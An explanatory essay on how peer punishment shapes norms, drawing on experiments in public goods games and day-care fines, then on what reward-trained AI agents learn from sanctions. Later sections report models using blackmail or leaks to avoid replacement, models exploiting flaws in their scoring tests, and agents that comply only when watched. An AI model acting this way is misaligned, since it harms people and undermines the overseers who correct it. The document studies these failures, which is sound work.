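Another test keeps the harmful act the same and changes how common it is. If people punish departures from a descriptive norm (what most people do, whether or not anyone enforces it), they should punish free riding less when many others do it. *Do descriptive social norms drive peer punishment* (Li, Molleman and van Dolder, 2021) tested this online with 999 Americans.

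Participants played in pairs, each choosing to cooperate or defect. Each earned 18 points if both cooperated and 16 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 25 and the other player 9. A partner's defection therefore reduced a player's earnings by 9 points, whatever that player had chosen. Players could then assign up to 10 deduction points to a partner who had defected, giving up some of their own earnings at the usual rate. They could not punish a partner who had cooperated, so the experiment did not test the punishment of generosity.

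In one experiment, 498 people decided how harshly to punish a defector in each of 11 situations, which differed only in how many members of a reference group had cooperated. The reference group was 50 people who had played earlier and couldn't affect the earnings of the punisher or the defector. One of the situations was real and determined the payments. Participants didn't know which one, so they had reason to take them all seriously.

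On average, people punished defection only slightly more when cooperation was common, but individuals varied a great deal. Just over a third never punished. Of those who did, 33.7 per cent punished more as cooperation became more common, assigning an average of 1.6 points when almost nobody in the reference group cooperated and 6.3 when almost everybody did. Li and colleagues call this group, which made up a little over a fifth of all participants, norm enforcers. Another 30.2 per cent of punishers always assigned the same number of points, and 19.5 per cent punished less as cooperation became more common.

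The other experiment, with 501 people, varied how severely the reference group had punished defectors. This had a larger effect. Among those who punished, 45.5 per cent were conformist punishers, who punished more when the reference group did. They assigned an average of 0.8 points when the group assigned none and 6.5 when it assigned 10, and many copied the group's average. Almost a third of the punishers ignored what the group had done.

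Some of the people who always assigned the same number of points seem to have had a different aim. Among those who had cooperated, the most common fine was 8 points, which left both the punisher (9 − 8) and the defector (25 − 24) with 1 point. Li and colleagues suggest that these players wanted to eliminate the inequality rather than answer an unkind act. Their fines depend on whether they end up behind their partner, so the behaviour of strangers doesn't affect them.

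The norm enforcers are evidence that rarity can make people punish a harmful act more severely, but the evidence depends partly on the method. Li and colleagues acknowledge that asking for a decision in every possible situation may exaggerate how much people respond to differences between situations. Someone who has to answer the same question 11 times may feel that the answers should vary. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* therefore let participants experience the cooperation rate by pairing them with partners who mostly cooperated or mostly defected. If punishment enforced conformity, people should have punished defection less often when most of their partners defected, but the study did not find this.

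Cost can also make punishment look like a reaction to rarity. Suppose a player wants to assign 2 points to every free rider, at 1 token per point. This costs her 2 tokens if there is one free rider and 6 if there are three. The price may stop her from punishing three, even though she disapproves just as much. *Defectors, not norm violators, are punished by third-parties* removed this difference by charging a fixed fee for punishing any number of players. Onlookers then directed almost all their punishment at defectors, whether or not defection was typical.

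The price of punishing can't explain the results of Li and colleagues, because their participants only ever had one partner to punish. Together, these experiments suggest that rarity has a modest effect on how much people punish harmful acts, and that many people punish such acts even when they are common. In the invented gardening forum, by contrast, nobody objected to the usual advice about insecticide.

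### When contributing wastes money

In the games described so far, a player who withholds money harms the other players individually and also leaves the group with less in total. Punishers could be reacting to either loss. In the experiment on bad social norms mentioned in the opening section, Abbink, Gangadharan, Handfield and Thrasher (2017) separated the two by changing the payoffs.

The participants were 232 students at Monash University in Melbourne, who played in groups of four for 20 rounds. Each player received 30 tokens per round and could contribute up to 20 of them. Half the groups could punish at the usual price. The table compares the payoffs with those of the ordinary game.

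| Return to each player per token | Net cost to the giver | Total gain to the other three | Effect on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (ordinary game) | 0.6 | 1.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

With a return of 0.25, contributing only moves money from one player to the others. With a return of 0.2, contributing destroys money, so the group does best if nobody contributes.

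Players who couldn't punish contributed little, averaging 1.6 tokens per round when the return was 0.25 and 0.7 tokens when it was 0.2. The option to punish raised these averages to 5.6 and 3.4, both statistically significant increases. Every player had to pass a quiz on the payoffs before the game, so they probably didn't misunderstand the arithmetic.

At a return of 0.2, players in the groups with punishment earned 10.8 tokens less over the whole experiment. Their higher contributions alone account for this loss, since they contributed 2.7 more tokens per round and lost 0.2 on each, which comes to 10.8 over 20 rounds. Fines reduced their earnings further. In the first 19 rounds, the amount of punishment per group averaged 39, with a median of 12. If these are deduction points, each of which destroys 4 tokens, the fines cost the average player about 39 tokens, far more than the extra contributions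 did.

Suppose all four players start with 30 tokens and give 10 at a return of 0.2. The pot holds 40 tokens and pays each player 8, so everyone ends the round with 28. If one player gives nothing instead, the pot pays each player only 6, leaving the three contributors with 26 each and the refuser with 36. The refusal raises the group's total from 112 to 114, but each contributor loses 2 tokens. Every player would have had 30 if nobody had contributed.

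The contributors therefore have reason to resent a player whose refusal to contribute helps the group. If each of them assigns him one deduction point, he loses 9 tokens and finishes with 27, which is less than the 28 he would have had by contributing. One point from each contributor is enough to make wasting 10 tokens the more profitable choice for him.

This experiment is strong evidence that players can punish behavior that causes no loss to the group as a whole. But the refuser did cost the punishers money, so it doesn't show that they punished mere difference. Difference is also a poor explanation for these fines because low contributions were common. Many players gave very little, some gave a great deal, and relatively few gave an amount in between. Yet high contributors did most of the punishing, and low contributors received most of the punishment.

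Loss to the punisher fits better, though the comparison with the target seems to matter as well as the number of tokens lost. Nicklisch and Wolff (2011) found that players in an ordinary public goods game received more punishment the more they kept, and that this effect became much stronger once they gave less than the person punishing them. Each withheld token costs the punisher the same amount whether the target gave more or less than the punisher, but when the target gave less, the punisher has less money than the target. The 8-point fines in the study by Li and colleagues fit the same explanation.

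Onlookers' punishment is harder to explain this way, since they lose nothing when one stranger cheats another, yet some of them pay to punish the cheat. *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit* proposes that they too are defending their own interests, against a loss they expect rather than one they have suffered. On this account, people evolved in small communities, where someone who mistreated a neighbour might well mistreat them next, and they still react to strangers as if this were true.

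### Whether the players thought they were enforcing a rule

Revenge can't easily explain the fines in the Melbourne experiment. The players didn't know who had punished them, and the software reassigned their labels every round. When Abbink and colleagues asked afterwards why they had punished, the players mostly mentioned fairness and raising contributions. But people may give flattering explanations, and a player who wants to raise contributions could be extorting money from the group.

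Abbink and colleagues therefore asked another 115 people to rate how appropriate each possible contribution was in the game with a return of 0.2. Raters could earn an extra 10 Australian dollars by choosing the most common answer, which gave them a reason to report what they thought others believed, rather than their own opinion. More than half rated giving nothing as very inappropriate, so most raters expected others to condemn the choice that was best for the group. At least half rated each contribution above nine tokens as somewhat or very appropriate.

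Some raters judged contributions in the last round after seeing how a real group had played the first 19. Their judgements were less extreme, and they no longer rated positive contributions as significantly more appropriate than giving nothing. However, among the 30 who saw groups that could punish, those who had seen more punishment approved less of giving nothing (rank correlation −0.665).

This suggests, but doesn't prove, that people partly work out what is wrong by watching what others punish. Groups that punished more may also have contributed more, and the raters saw the contributions too. The 30 raters also saw only 15 groups, with two raters per group. Even so, the finding is consistent with the online experiment, in which conformist punishers punished defection more severely when they learned that others did.

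We can't tell from the ratings exactly which rule people had in mind. It could have been fairness, meaning that anyone who benefits from others' contributions must give a similar amount, or generosity, meaning that people with money should share it. Abbink and colleagues point out that informal norms usually concern types of action, because a group can't easily recalculate the consequences each time and agree on a new rule. Contributing looks like sharing, and sharing usually helps. They compare contributing to exchanging Christmas gifts, which can be both generous and wasteful.

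### Why punishment could keep any rule in place

Abbink and colleagues tested a claim from cultural evolution theory that Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1992) stated in the title of their paper, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. They included "or anything else" because their explanation works equally well for useful, wasteful and harmless rules.

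Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain that punishers make a sacrifice that benefits everyone, so members who cooperate but leave the punishing to others do better than the punishers. Researchers call these members second-order free riders. If members copy whoever does best, punishers gradually disappear, and no one is left to punish those who don't cooperate.

Boyd and Richerson's solution is to also punish people who fail to punish. For a simplified version, take the wasteful game with a return of 0.2 and suppose the rule is that everyone gives 10 tokens. Each member assigns one deduction point to anyone who breaks the rule and one to anyone who failed to punish when they should have.

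1. Giving 10 tokens costs a member 8, since 2 come back from the pot. If she keeps them, the other three assign her a point each and she loses 9. She does better by giving.
2. Now suppose another member forgets to give. Punishing him costs her 1 token. If she doesn't, she saves that token, but the others fine her in the next round. She loses 9 tokens if all three do so, and 6 if the original offender takes no part. She does better by punishing.
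3. The others must now decide whether to fine a member who failed to punish. They face the same choice, because failing to fine her would also be an offence. They too can save 1 token only by risking a loss of 6 or 9. The same reasoning applies however long the chain becomes.

In general, let n be the number of members, c the cost of obeying the rule, k the cost of assigning a fine and p the loss it causes. When everyone else enforces the rule, a member does best to obey it and to punish one offender if

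c < (n − 1) × p  and  k < (n − 1) × p

In the example, c is 8, k is 1 and (n − 1) × p is 9, so both conditions hold. Neither depends on whether the rule benefits the group. Each member would do best to comply whether they were paying 8 tokens to maintain a dam, to fill a pot that wastes their money or to wear a particular hat.

Enforcement is also cheap once the rule is established, because members pay to impose fines only when someone makes a mistake. In the example, the group still loses 2 tokens per player each round compared with giving nothing, but it may go many rounds without a fine. An observer who saw only the obedience could not tell a wasteful rule from a useful one.

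### What the result assumes

Most of the group must already be enforcing the rule. A lone enforcer among three members who give nothing would pay 8 tokens to contribute and 3 more to fine each of them one point. Each of the others would lose 3 tokens, less than the 8 it would cost to comply, so they would have no reason to change. The result therefore explains how a rule can persist, but not how it becomes common or why a group has one rule rather than another.

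Members must also be able to see who punishes and who doesn't. Players in the 16 cities and the Melbourne experiment couldn't see this, so they couldn't single out second-order free riders. The Melbourne groups still kept up their wasteful contributions for 20 rounds, which shows that people sometimes enforce a bad rule without this extra layer of punishment but doesn't directly test Boyd and Richerson's mechanism.

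The interaction has to continue, too, because in the example the fine for failing to punish comes one round later. With a possible loss of 9 tokens, the threat works only if the chance of another round is greater than one in nine, and it fails in a round that everyone knows is the last. The calculation also assumes that members agree on who broke the rule, can't leave the group and care only about their earnings. In Boyd and Richerson's own model, nobody needs to calculate, because strategies that earn more become more common.

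The assumption that people punish non-punishers may be the least realistic. *Cultural universals and cultural differences in metanorms about peer punishment* asked people in several countries how they viewed those who punished someone for misusing a shared resource and those who didn't. People in three Western countries and Japan viewed the punishers relatively negatively, while views in Pakistan, the United Arab Emirates, Russia and China were more neutral. In all the countries, people considered punishment more appropriate when the whole group carried it out than when one person did. People who don't punish may therefore face little risk of being punished for it, at least when the group hasn't decided together to punish.

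Conformist punishers could fill this gap, because they punish when others do, without needing any threat. Li and colleagues built a model of this, in which each member cooperates if they believe that more than half the population punishes defectors. Some members always punish defection, some never do, and the rest do so only when they believe that most others cooperate or that most others punish. When mistakes are very rare, cooperation wins in the long run if

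share who always punish + ½ × share who punish conditionally > ½

Conditional punishers count only half as much as those who always punish, because they help preserve whichever state the population is already in. For example, if 30 per cent always punish, more than 40 per cent must punish conditionally.

In simulations where 30 per cent of the population always punished and nobody punished conditionally, cooperation never became established. Adding norm enforcers stabilised cooperation where it already existed, but it could take a long time to appear where it didn't. With conformist punishers, cooperation started quickly because a few accidental fines could set off more, but it could collapse when these punishers underestimated how many others were punishing. Populations with both types moved to cooperation quickly and stayed there.

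The model covers only a rule that benefits everyone, but a conformist punisher doesn't consider whether a rule is beneficial when deciding whether to punish. The same chain of imitation could therefore establish a wasteful rule if enough people began by punishing those who broke it.

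## What a reward-maximising learner would take from these sanctions

Suppose one of the four players in the public goods game is an artificial agent trained to earn as much as possible. A student who is fined may feel ashamed, plan revenge or conclude that she has broken a rule. Reinforcement learning only makes a contribution more or less likely according to what the agent earned from it. What the agent learns from its groupmates therefore depends on how much their fines change when its contribution changes. The data from the 16 cities allow a rough estimate of that change.

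### What an extra token has to save

An extra token in the pot costs the agent 0.6 tokens, because 0.4 come back. A deduction point costs it 3. Adding the token therefore pays only if it lowers the agent's punishment by more than

0.6 / 3 = 0.2 deduction points

This is the total for all three groupmates, so each has to spend about 0.07 tokens less on punishing the agent. Andrews's general estimate of 0.05 to 0.10 tokens includes this threshold, so whether the agent gains by contributing depends on the city.

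Herrmann and colleagues found that Boston's players gave 18 tokens on average and spent 2.74 on punishing someone who gave far less. If the agent's groupmates give 18 each, it saves 18 × 0.6 = 10.8 tokens by giving nothing instead of 18. But it can expect 3 × 2.74 = 8.2 deduction points, which cost it 24.7 tokens.

The true difference is a little smaller, because players who gave 18 tokens sometimes received fines too. Andrews, in an online appendix to the same paper, provides the figures for a correction. They yield an equation for each city that predicts how many tokens a player spends on punishing a groupmate. With p for the punisher's contribution and t for the target's, the Boston equation is

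tokens spent = −0.517 + 0.175p + 0.027t − 0.009pt

If p is 18, the prediction is 2.63 tokens when the target gives nothing and 0.20 when the target also gives 18. With three such groupmates, matching their contribution costs the agent 10.8 tokens and saves it 7.3 deduction points, or 21.9 tokens.

The equation for Muscat, where antisocial punishment was highest, is

tokens spent = 0.631 + 0.068p + 0.029t − 0.003pt

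Players there gave 9.9 tokens on average. At that level the two terms containing t almost cancel out, so each groupmate spends about 1.30 tokens fining the agent whatever it gives. These fines take about 11.7 tokens from the agent, so it does best to give nothing and save the 5.9 tokens that matching the others would cost.

The table adds the other two cities with the most antisocial punishment. In each row, the three groupmates give the city's average.

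| City | Groupmates' contribution | Points from each if the agent gives nothing | Points from each if it matches them | Cost of matching (tokens) | Fines avoided (tokens) | Net effect of matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 18.0 | 2.63 | 0.20 | 10.8 | 21.9 | +11.1 |
| Athens | 5.7 | 1.55 | 0.94 | 3.4 | 5.5 | +2.1 |
| Riyadh | 6.9 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 4.1 | 0.4 | −3.7 |
| Muscat | 9.9 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 5.9 | 0.1 | −5.9 |

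Surprisingly, an agent in Athens would gain by contributing as much as the others. Players there punished generous groupmates nearly as much as players in Muscat did, but they punished people who contributed nothing even more heavily. A learner responds to the difference between the fines for two contributions, and that difference can be large enough to make contributing worthwhile even in a city with a great deal of antisocial punishment.

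The students in Athens nevertheless gave little, which shows that people don't react to fines as this agent would. Fu and Putterman estimate that for each point from someone who had given more, the target's next contribution rose by 1.64 tokens in Boston, 0.53 in Athens and 0.37 in Muscat. Points from players who had given the same or less were followed by a drop of 0.44 tokens in Muscat and no clear change in the other two cities.

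Muscat's flat average also combines opposite tendencies. In Andrews's raw averages for Muscat and Riyadh together, players who gave between 10 and 19 tokens spent 2.07 tokens on punishing someone who gave nothing and 1.00 on someone who gave all 20. Players who gave nothing themselves did the reverse, spending 0.70 on a fellow free rider and 1.31 on a full contributor. Those who gave all 20 punished other full contributors hardest of all, spending 2.53 tokens. Several of these averages rest on fewer than 100 observations, but they suggest that what an agent learned would depend on which three people it was grouped with. Bruhin and colleagues found that about three quarters of the students in the 16 cities kept the same punishment style from the first five rounds to the last five, so an agent that trained with the same people for long enough could adapt to them.

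The Boston result also depends on the groupmates. According to the equation, giving an extra token there increases the agent's reward only if the others give more than about 10 tokens. In a group that gives 5, the agent would learn to keep everything, even though each token it keeps would still reduce the others' earnings by the same amount.

The agent's reward does not include what the others gain from its contribution. When its Boston groupmates give 18 tokens, each extra token the agent gives saves it about 1.2 tokens in fines. In the wasteful game that Abbink and colleagues ran with a return of 0.2, giving a token costs the agent 0.8 tokens. If players there imposed Boston's fines, the agent would learn to contribute just as it does in the useful game, and the group would lose money.

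These estimates come from linear equations with rounded coefficients, and the Muscat data cover only 13 groups. The estimates are also for a single round, so they leave out any effect the agent's contributions have on what others give later. If its contributions encourage others to give more, and its training counts later rounds, the agent has a reason to contribute that doesn't depend on fines.

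### When sanctions are the whole reward

The engineer with the forum votes has no record of what each member gained or lost. We can imitate that in the game by ignoring the tokens the agent earns and making its reward minus the number of deduction points it receives. Keeping tokens no longer adds to its reward, so even a slight fall in punishment is a reason to contribute.

Giving 18 tokens instead of none raises the reward by 7.3 in the Boston example, while giving 9.9 instead of none raises it by about 0.02 in the Muscat example. The agent in Muscat still receives nearly four points of punishment a round, but the algorithm compares scores with their average, which cancels out any fine that doesn't depend on what the agent does. Chance differences in the fines would push its contributions up in one batch and down in the next. The agent would probably keep roughly the habits it had before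 training, even though its groupmates had spent a lot of money correcting it.

A model learns less from a forum where every reply gets three downvotes than from one where only the bad replies get any, even though the first forum produces more data. An engineer who only counts complaints could easily miss this difference.

Sanctions for being different would produce yet another pattern, in which the agent doesn't learn to give more than its groupmates do. Suppose the groupmates all give m tokens and together assign k deduction points for every token by which the agent's contribution differs from m, in either direction. If sanctions are the whole reward, the agent settles at m, whether m is 2 or 18. If its earnings count too, each extra token it gives, up to m, costs it 0.6 and saves it 3k in deductions, so it rises to m when k is greater than 0.2 and keeps all its tokens when k is less than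 0.2.

If the groupmates instead fined the agent for every token it withheld, the fines would keep falling until it gave all 20. So when a group's custom is to give 8 tokens, an agent that learned from sanctions for difference should give 8, while one that learned from sanctions for harm should give 20. When the custom is to give all 20, both agents do so, and we can't tell from their behaviour which sanctions they learned from.

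### A signal that only seems to follow harm

An engineer who checks a set of votes before using them faces the same difficulty. Sanctions can correlate strongly with harm simply because harmful acts happen to be unusual, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the voters were punishing harm. An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be.

Suppose a group's sanctions follow the formula

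sanction = 0.3 × harm + 0.7 × unusualness

Harm and unusualness are both standardised, which means that the average act scores 0 and a score of 1 is one standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, above the average. Unusualness therefore counts for more than twice as much as harm. If the correlation between harm and unusualness is r, then

correlation of sanction with harm = (0.3 + 0.7r) / √(0.58 + 0.42r)

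The numerator contains the direct effect of harm, 0.3, and the part due to harm's association with unusualness, 0.7r. The denominator is the standard deviation of the sanctions.

Suppose that half of all acts are harmful and half are unusual, and that the engineer treats an above-average sanction as a sign of harm. The last column shows how many of 1,000 acts the engineer would classify correctly.

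| Correlation of harm with unusualness | Correlation of sanction with harm | Correlation of sanction with unusualness | Acts classified correctly, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 900 |
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 500 |
| −0.5 | −0.08 | 0.90 | 250 |

The members react to a given act the same way in all three rows, and only the mix of acts changes. In the first group, most customs are harmless and most harmful acts break them, so the votes look like an excellent guide to harm. In the last group, harmful acts tend to be customary, so the votes predict harm less accurately than chance.

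A correlation of 0.90 isn't evidence that the members care about harm. If they punished only unusualness, the sanctions in the first group would still correlate with harm at 0.8.

A system can easily move from the first row to the last. The engineer may fit a reward model on one forum and use it on another with worse customs, or the original forum's customs may change. For example, the gardeners' votes might have tracked harm well until most of the regulars started spraying open flowers. A reward model fitted to the older votes may have learned to score harm, unusualness or some mixture of the two, and the engineer could hardly tell which from its accuracy on those votes.

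### Scoring the revealing cases separately

The remedy is to score the revealing cases, such as the Latin names and the insecticide, separately from the rest. In the invented example, where harmful and unusual acts each score +1 and their opposites −1, the formula gives these sanctions:

| | Unusual | Common |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| Harmless | +0.4 | −1.0 |

A harmless but unusual act is sanctioned more heavily than a harmful but common one. On the forum, using Latin names gets more downvotes than giving advice that kills bees. The sanctions for the four combinations of harm and unusualness stay the same however strongly the two correlate in the group, so comparing them works even where the overall correlation is misleading.

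Comparing the two revealing cells shows whether harm or unusualness has the stronger influence, but the engineer needs the whole table to measure each one. Among common acts, harm raises the sanction from −1.0 to −0.4, a difference of 0.6. Among harmless acts, unusualness raises it from −1.0 to +0.4, a difference of 1.4. The remaining cell, for acts that are both harmful and unusual, shows whether the two effects simply add up. They may not, because the norm enforcers in the online experiment by Li and colleagues punished the same harmful act more severely when it was rare.

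A random sample is a poor way to run this test. In the group where harm and unusualness correlate at 0.8, only about five acts in 100 fall into each of the two revealing cells. An engineer who reads 20 threads might find one example of each kind and dismiss both as noise. It is better to search for such cases or write them, and to make the harmful examples in the two columns equally serious.

The harm scores must come from somewhere other than the sanctions. For the insecticide reply, the engineer could ask a beekeeper or count dead colonies, but counting complaints would measure the members' reactions a second time. She also has to decide whose losses count. If she includes only the voters' losses, she will put advice that hurts outsiders in the harmless row.

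The same four kinds of case can test the members' votes, the reward model's scores and the finished agent's behaviour. If the votes pass but the reward model fails, the problem arose in fitting the model. If the reward model passes but the agent fails, the problem arose later. Testing only the agent would reveal a problem but not the stage at which it arose.

### Fines in Haifa's day-care centres

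Even when sanctions track harm perfectly, an agent may learn only how much reward it loses for a violation. People sometimes respond to penalties this way. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied parents who picked up their children late from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, which meant a teacher had to stay behind. For four weeks they only counted late arrivals, and then they introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres but not at the other four.

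The fine was 10 shekels per child, less than three dollars at the time, for a delay of ten minutes or more. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The centres announced the fine on their noticeboards, added it to the monthly bill and withdrew it without explanation after 12 weeks.

At the six centres with the fine, late arrivals rose from an average of 8 a week to 16. They stayed high after the fine ended, averaging about 19 a week over the last four weeks. At the other four centres, the average fell gradually from 10 to 8.

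Gneezy and Rustichini explain the increase by what parents could infer from the fine. The contract specified no consequence for lateness, so a parent who was often late had reason to worry about something serious, such as losing their child's place. Once the centre set a fine, parents could conclude that nothing worse would happen. The parents tested this gradually over the first few weeks and still believed it after the centre removed the fine.

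Gneezy and Rustichini's study shows that a penalty can leave people less inclined to obey a rule than they were without it, and that removing the penalty may not restore the earlier behaviour. The effect isn't a general law, and the study covers only ten day-care centres in one part of one city. Gneezy and Rustichini think a very large fine would have stopped people coming late, and in later surveys that described a similar centre, respondents said a fine would make them more punctual.

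The parents already felt some obligation to be punctual and were guessing what the centre might do to them, whereas an agent that starts training with no information about the rule has nothing for a fine to weaken. A language model is somewhere in between, because it is trained on a great deal of text about obligations before it receives any reward.

### The argument that a reward conveys only a price

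Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, argue that rewards and penalties can teach an AI agent only that breaking a norm brings a penalty, which a large enough gain can outweigh. Their main example is an agent that negotiates by email and must not disclose the private messages it handles. A person who accepts this norm doesn't treat closing the deal as a reason to disclose anything. Another norm might still justify disclosure, for instance if a message revealed a threat to someone's safety. A penalty only adds a reason against disclosure, so the agent still counts closing the deal as a reason for it.

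The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Training changes the agent only through the rewards it assigns to behaviour in the episodes it scores.
2. A reward can make an act expensive, but it can't take the act off the list of options. An agent that weighs gains against costs will therefore break the norm when the gain is large enough.
3. Training charges the penalty only when someone or something notices the violation. An agent that always complies and one that complies only where violations would be noticed both pay nothing, so the penalties can't favour the first over the second.
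4. Training also rewards the agent for completing tasks. If an unnoticed violation is sometimes the only way to complete one, the second agent earns more, and training makes it more likely.
5. Once in use, agents mostly act where nobody scores them, and they may face larger gains than any in training.

Baum and colleagues add the moral premise that for some norms, such as keeping confidences, no gain to the agent's task should justify a violation. They conclude that developers should enforce these norms outside training, by making violations impossible. For example, an agent without access to a file can't read it, whatever it has learned. They accept that a penalty the agent can weigh against its gains may be enough for norms that people do treat as trade-offs, such as speed limits.

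The second and third steps describe separate weaknesses. Suppose a violation carries a penalty of 12 points, and members notice it half the time. The expected penalty is 6, so an agent that weighs penalties against gains will break the rule for a gain of 8 but not for a gain of 5. If members noticed every violation, the expected penalty would rise to 12, and the agent would no longer break the rule for a gain of 8, but it still would for a gain of 20. The parents in Haifa illustrate this second case, since they were sure that staff would notice when they came late.

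Peer sanctions are especially likely to miss harms that are hard to notice, because members can penalise only what they see and understand. The gardeners who follow the insecticide advice may never learn that it killed someone else's bees, in which case they won't penalise it, even though nobody has hidden anything.

As evidence, Baum and colleagues reinterpret experiments by others. In one, researchers placed 16 models in simulated companies where blackmail or leaking documents was the only way for the model to avoid replacement or reach its goal. Models from every developer did so at least occasionally, and two of the models used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs. In their written reasoning, models acknowledged that the act was wrong, and explicit instructions against such acts made them less frequent but did not stop them. The models seem to have recognised the norm but broken it for a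 larger gain.

It isn't decisive, though. Baum and colleagues note that scenarios built so that the only way out is harmful don't show how often such behaviour occurs in practice. They also report that the developer of one of the models traced the motive mainly to texts portraying AI as bent on preserving itself, which the model was trained on before any reward training. If so, the behaviour may come as much from imitation as from too low a penalty. Baum and colleagues reply that their claim is about how the model held the norm, not where its motive came from.

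### What the reward leaves open

The second step claims that a numerical reward can't encode the rule that a certain gain must not count as a reason, and that the agent chooses by weighing gains against losses. The strongest reply to the argument accepts the first claim and disputes the second. Reinforcement learning makes some behaviours more likely than others, but it doesn't determine how the network produces them. A model that loses points for Latin names may simply stop generating them, without estimating the penalty or what it could gain by using them.

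Baum and colleagues concede much of this. They write that their claim concerns what training encodes and favours, and that something like a genuine constraint might still emerge inside a network. They also describe two tendencies that could determine which kind of agent training produces when the rewards don't. Training may favour simple solutions, which would help an agent that always complies, because it never has to work out whether anyone would notice a violation. Or training may favour solutions that reuse abilities the model already has, such as recognising a test, which would help an agent that complies only when it might be caught. *Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026), an earlier version of the argument, takes no side between the two.

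The later paper does take a side, because of the fourth step. If conditional compliance earns more reward during training, the two agents no longer fit the data equally well, and we can't rely on simplicity to decide between them. The strength of this effect depends on how often an agent can succeed only through an unnoticed violation, which Baum and colleagues call an empirical question. A developer can weaken the fourth step by removing impossible tasks from training or by rewarding an agent for reporting that it is stuck.

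Experiments also show that the same behaviour in training can lead to different behaviour elsewhere, depending on the explanation that comes with it. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model on examples in which an assistant gave users insecure computer code without warning them. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to some questions unrelated to code. This didn't happen when the training examples contained the same answers but the users had asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

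That experiment trained the model on examples, not on rewards. Later in 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect with reinforcement learning. Their model learned to exploit flaws in the tests that scored its code, and began to behave badly in other settings too. When they added a line to the training instructions that presented such exploits as acceptable, the model still used them almost every time, but the bad behaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The scoring rewarded the same exploits in both cases, but with the added line the model learned them as part of the task rather than as cheating.

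Baum and colleagues also mention Anthropic's May 2026 report that later models never resorted to blackmail in the simulated companies after training on documents about Anthropic's principles and on fiction about ethical AI. They accept that the second step doesn't cover this kind of training, because the training doesn't penalise violations.

Those who hold that a trained agent learns only to weigh penalties against gains have two answers to evidence of this sort. The first is that an explanation is only an input, and scored behaviour still shapes how the model responds to it. The MacDiarmid experiment weakens this answer, because the scores rewarded the same exploits with and without the extra line, yet the results differed. The second is that tests only show how a model behaves when someone would notice a violation, so good results can't prove good conduct when no one would. That is correct,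 but it limits what we can prove about any agent and doesn't show that a particular agent has learned only to weigh penalties against gains. The argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on penalties alone where a single violation would be intolerable, but it is much weaker as a description of what every trained agent has learned.

A downvote contains no explanation, but members often add one in a comment. If the engineer trains one model on the votes alone and another on the votes plus comments such as "this kills bees", the second might also avoid other advice that harms pollinators, including advice nobody has voted on. The comments could equally teach the model a bad rule. If a member writes that Latin names are pretentious, the model may learn to avoid every technical term.

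### How to tell a rule from a price

Whether an agent keeps complying after the sanctions stop is weak evidence of what it has learned. Once training has ended, the agent's parameters no longer change, so it may go on avoiding Latin names for years on a forum where nobody minds them. If training continues without the sanctions, even a firmly learned rule may fade when breaking it brings some other reward. The day-care parents kept arriving late because of what they now believed about the centre, so that result can mislead here.

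Changing one incentive at a time is more informative. For example, the engineer can keep the sanction fixed and raise the reward for completing the task. An agent that has learned to weigh the sanction against the reward should start to break the norm once the reward is high enough, and at a lower reward when the sanction is small, whereas one that has learned the norm as a rule should change little.

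She can also keep the reward fixed and truthfully tell the agent that this group doesn't penalise the act. If the agent then gives more Latin names, it may have learned only to avoid the penalty, or it may have correctly understood that the group has no rule against them. The test is clearer for a harmful act, such as recommending the spray, because the harm is still a reason to refrain when there is no penalty.

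Finally, she can present the same harm in an unfamiliar form. A model that lost points for recommending one insecticide on open flowers might recommend a different product that is just as deadly to bees. That would suggest it had learned which words were penalised. If it warned against the new product as well, it would have learned something more general, though perhaps only that a wider range of recommendations would lose points. She would still need to raise the reward for recommending the product and see whether the model still warned against it.

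## Simulated agents that learned a taboo on harmless berries

Tests like these are easier to run in a simulation, where researchers decide which acts do damage and which acts the group punishes. One line of simulations began with the question of why people enforce many rules that seem to make no difference to anyone's welfare.

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) illustrates the puzzle with the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, keep the arrows warm in smoke and carry far more than they need. In one season they took 402 arrows on nine foraging trips and used nine of them. One man makes longer arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him for it.

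Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that harmless rules let members find out at little risk whether others enforce rules. In their simulation, 100 agents repeatedly meet in pairs, one as a possible victim and the other as a bystander. An outsider then breaks a rule unless the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point when the outsider obeys it and loses 1 when the outsider breaks it. If the rule is harmless, the victim's score stays the same, but the victim still sees whether the bystander would have punished. Punishers give up a small part of their score to show that they punish. Any agent can leave the group permanently, and should leave if it expects fewer than half of the others to punish.

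Harmless rules helped when agents were unsure how many others would punish. In one scenario 60 per cent of agents punished, but every agent began with only a vague idea of that share. When nine meetings in ten concerned harmless rules, about three quarters of the groups survived for 250 important meetings per agent, with 50 members on average. Groups with few harmless rules lost most of their members. When only 40 per cent punished, and agents were better off leaving, groups with many harmless rules broke up sooner.

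The advantage disappeared when agents already had a good estimate of how many others punished, because they then lost points to fees on harmless rules and learned nothing from them. With a fee of 0.02 points and nine harmless meetings for every important one, the fees equaled or exceeded a punisher's expected gain, and such groups soon collapsed.

These agents knew every rule from the start. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield then joined researchers at DeepMind to study agents that had no concept of a rule and had to learn by trial and error.

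### A poison that acts too late

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which eight agents at a time wander around a small grid and eat berries of 24 colours. Each berry is worth 4 points, and there are enough for everyone. Pink berries also bring 4 points at first, but they are poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent eats one, every berry it eats brings only 1 point.

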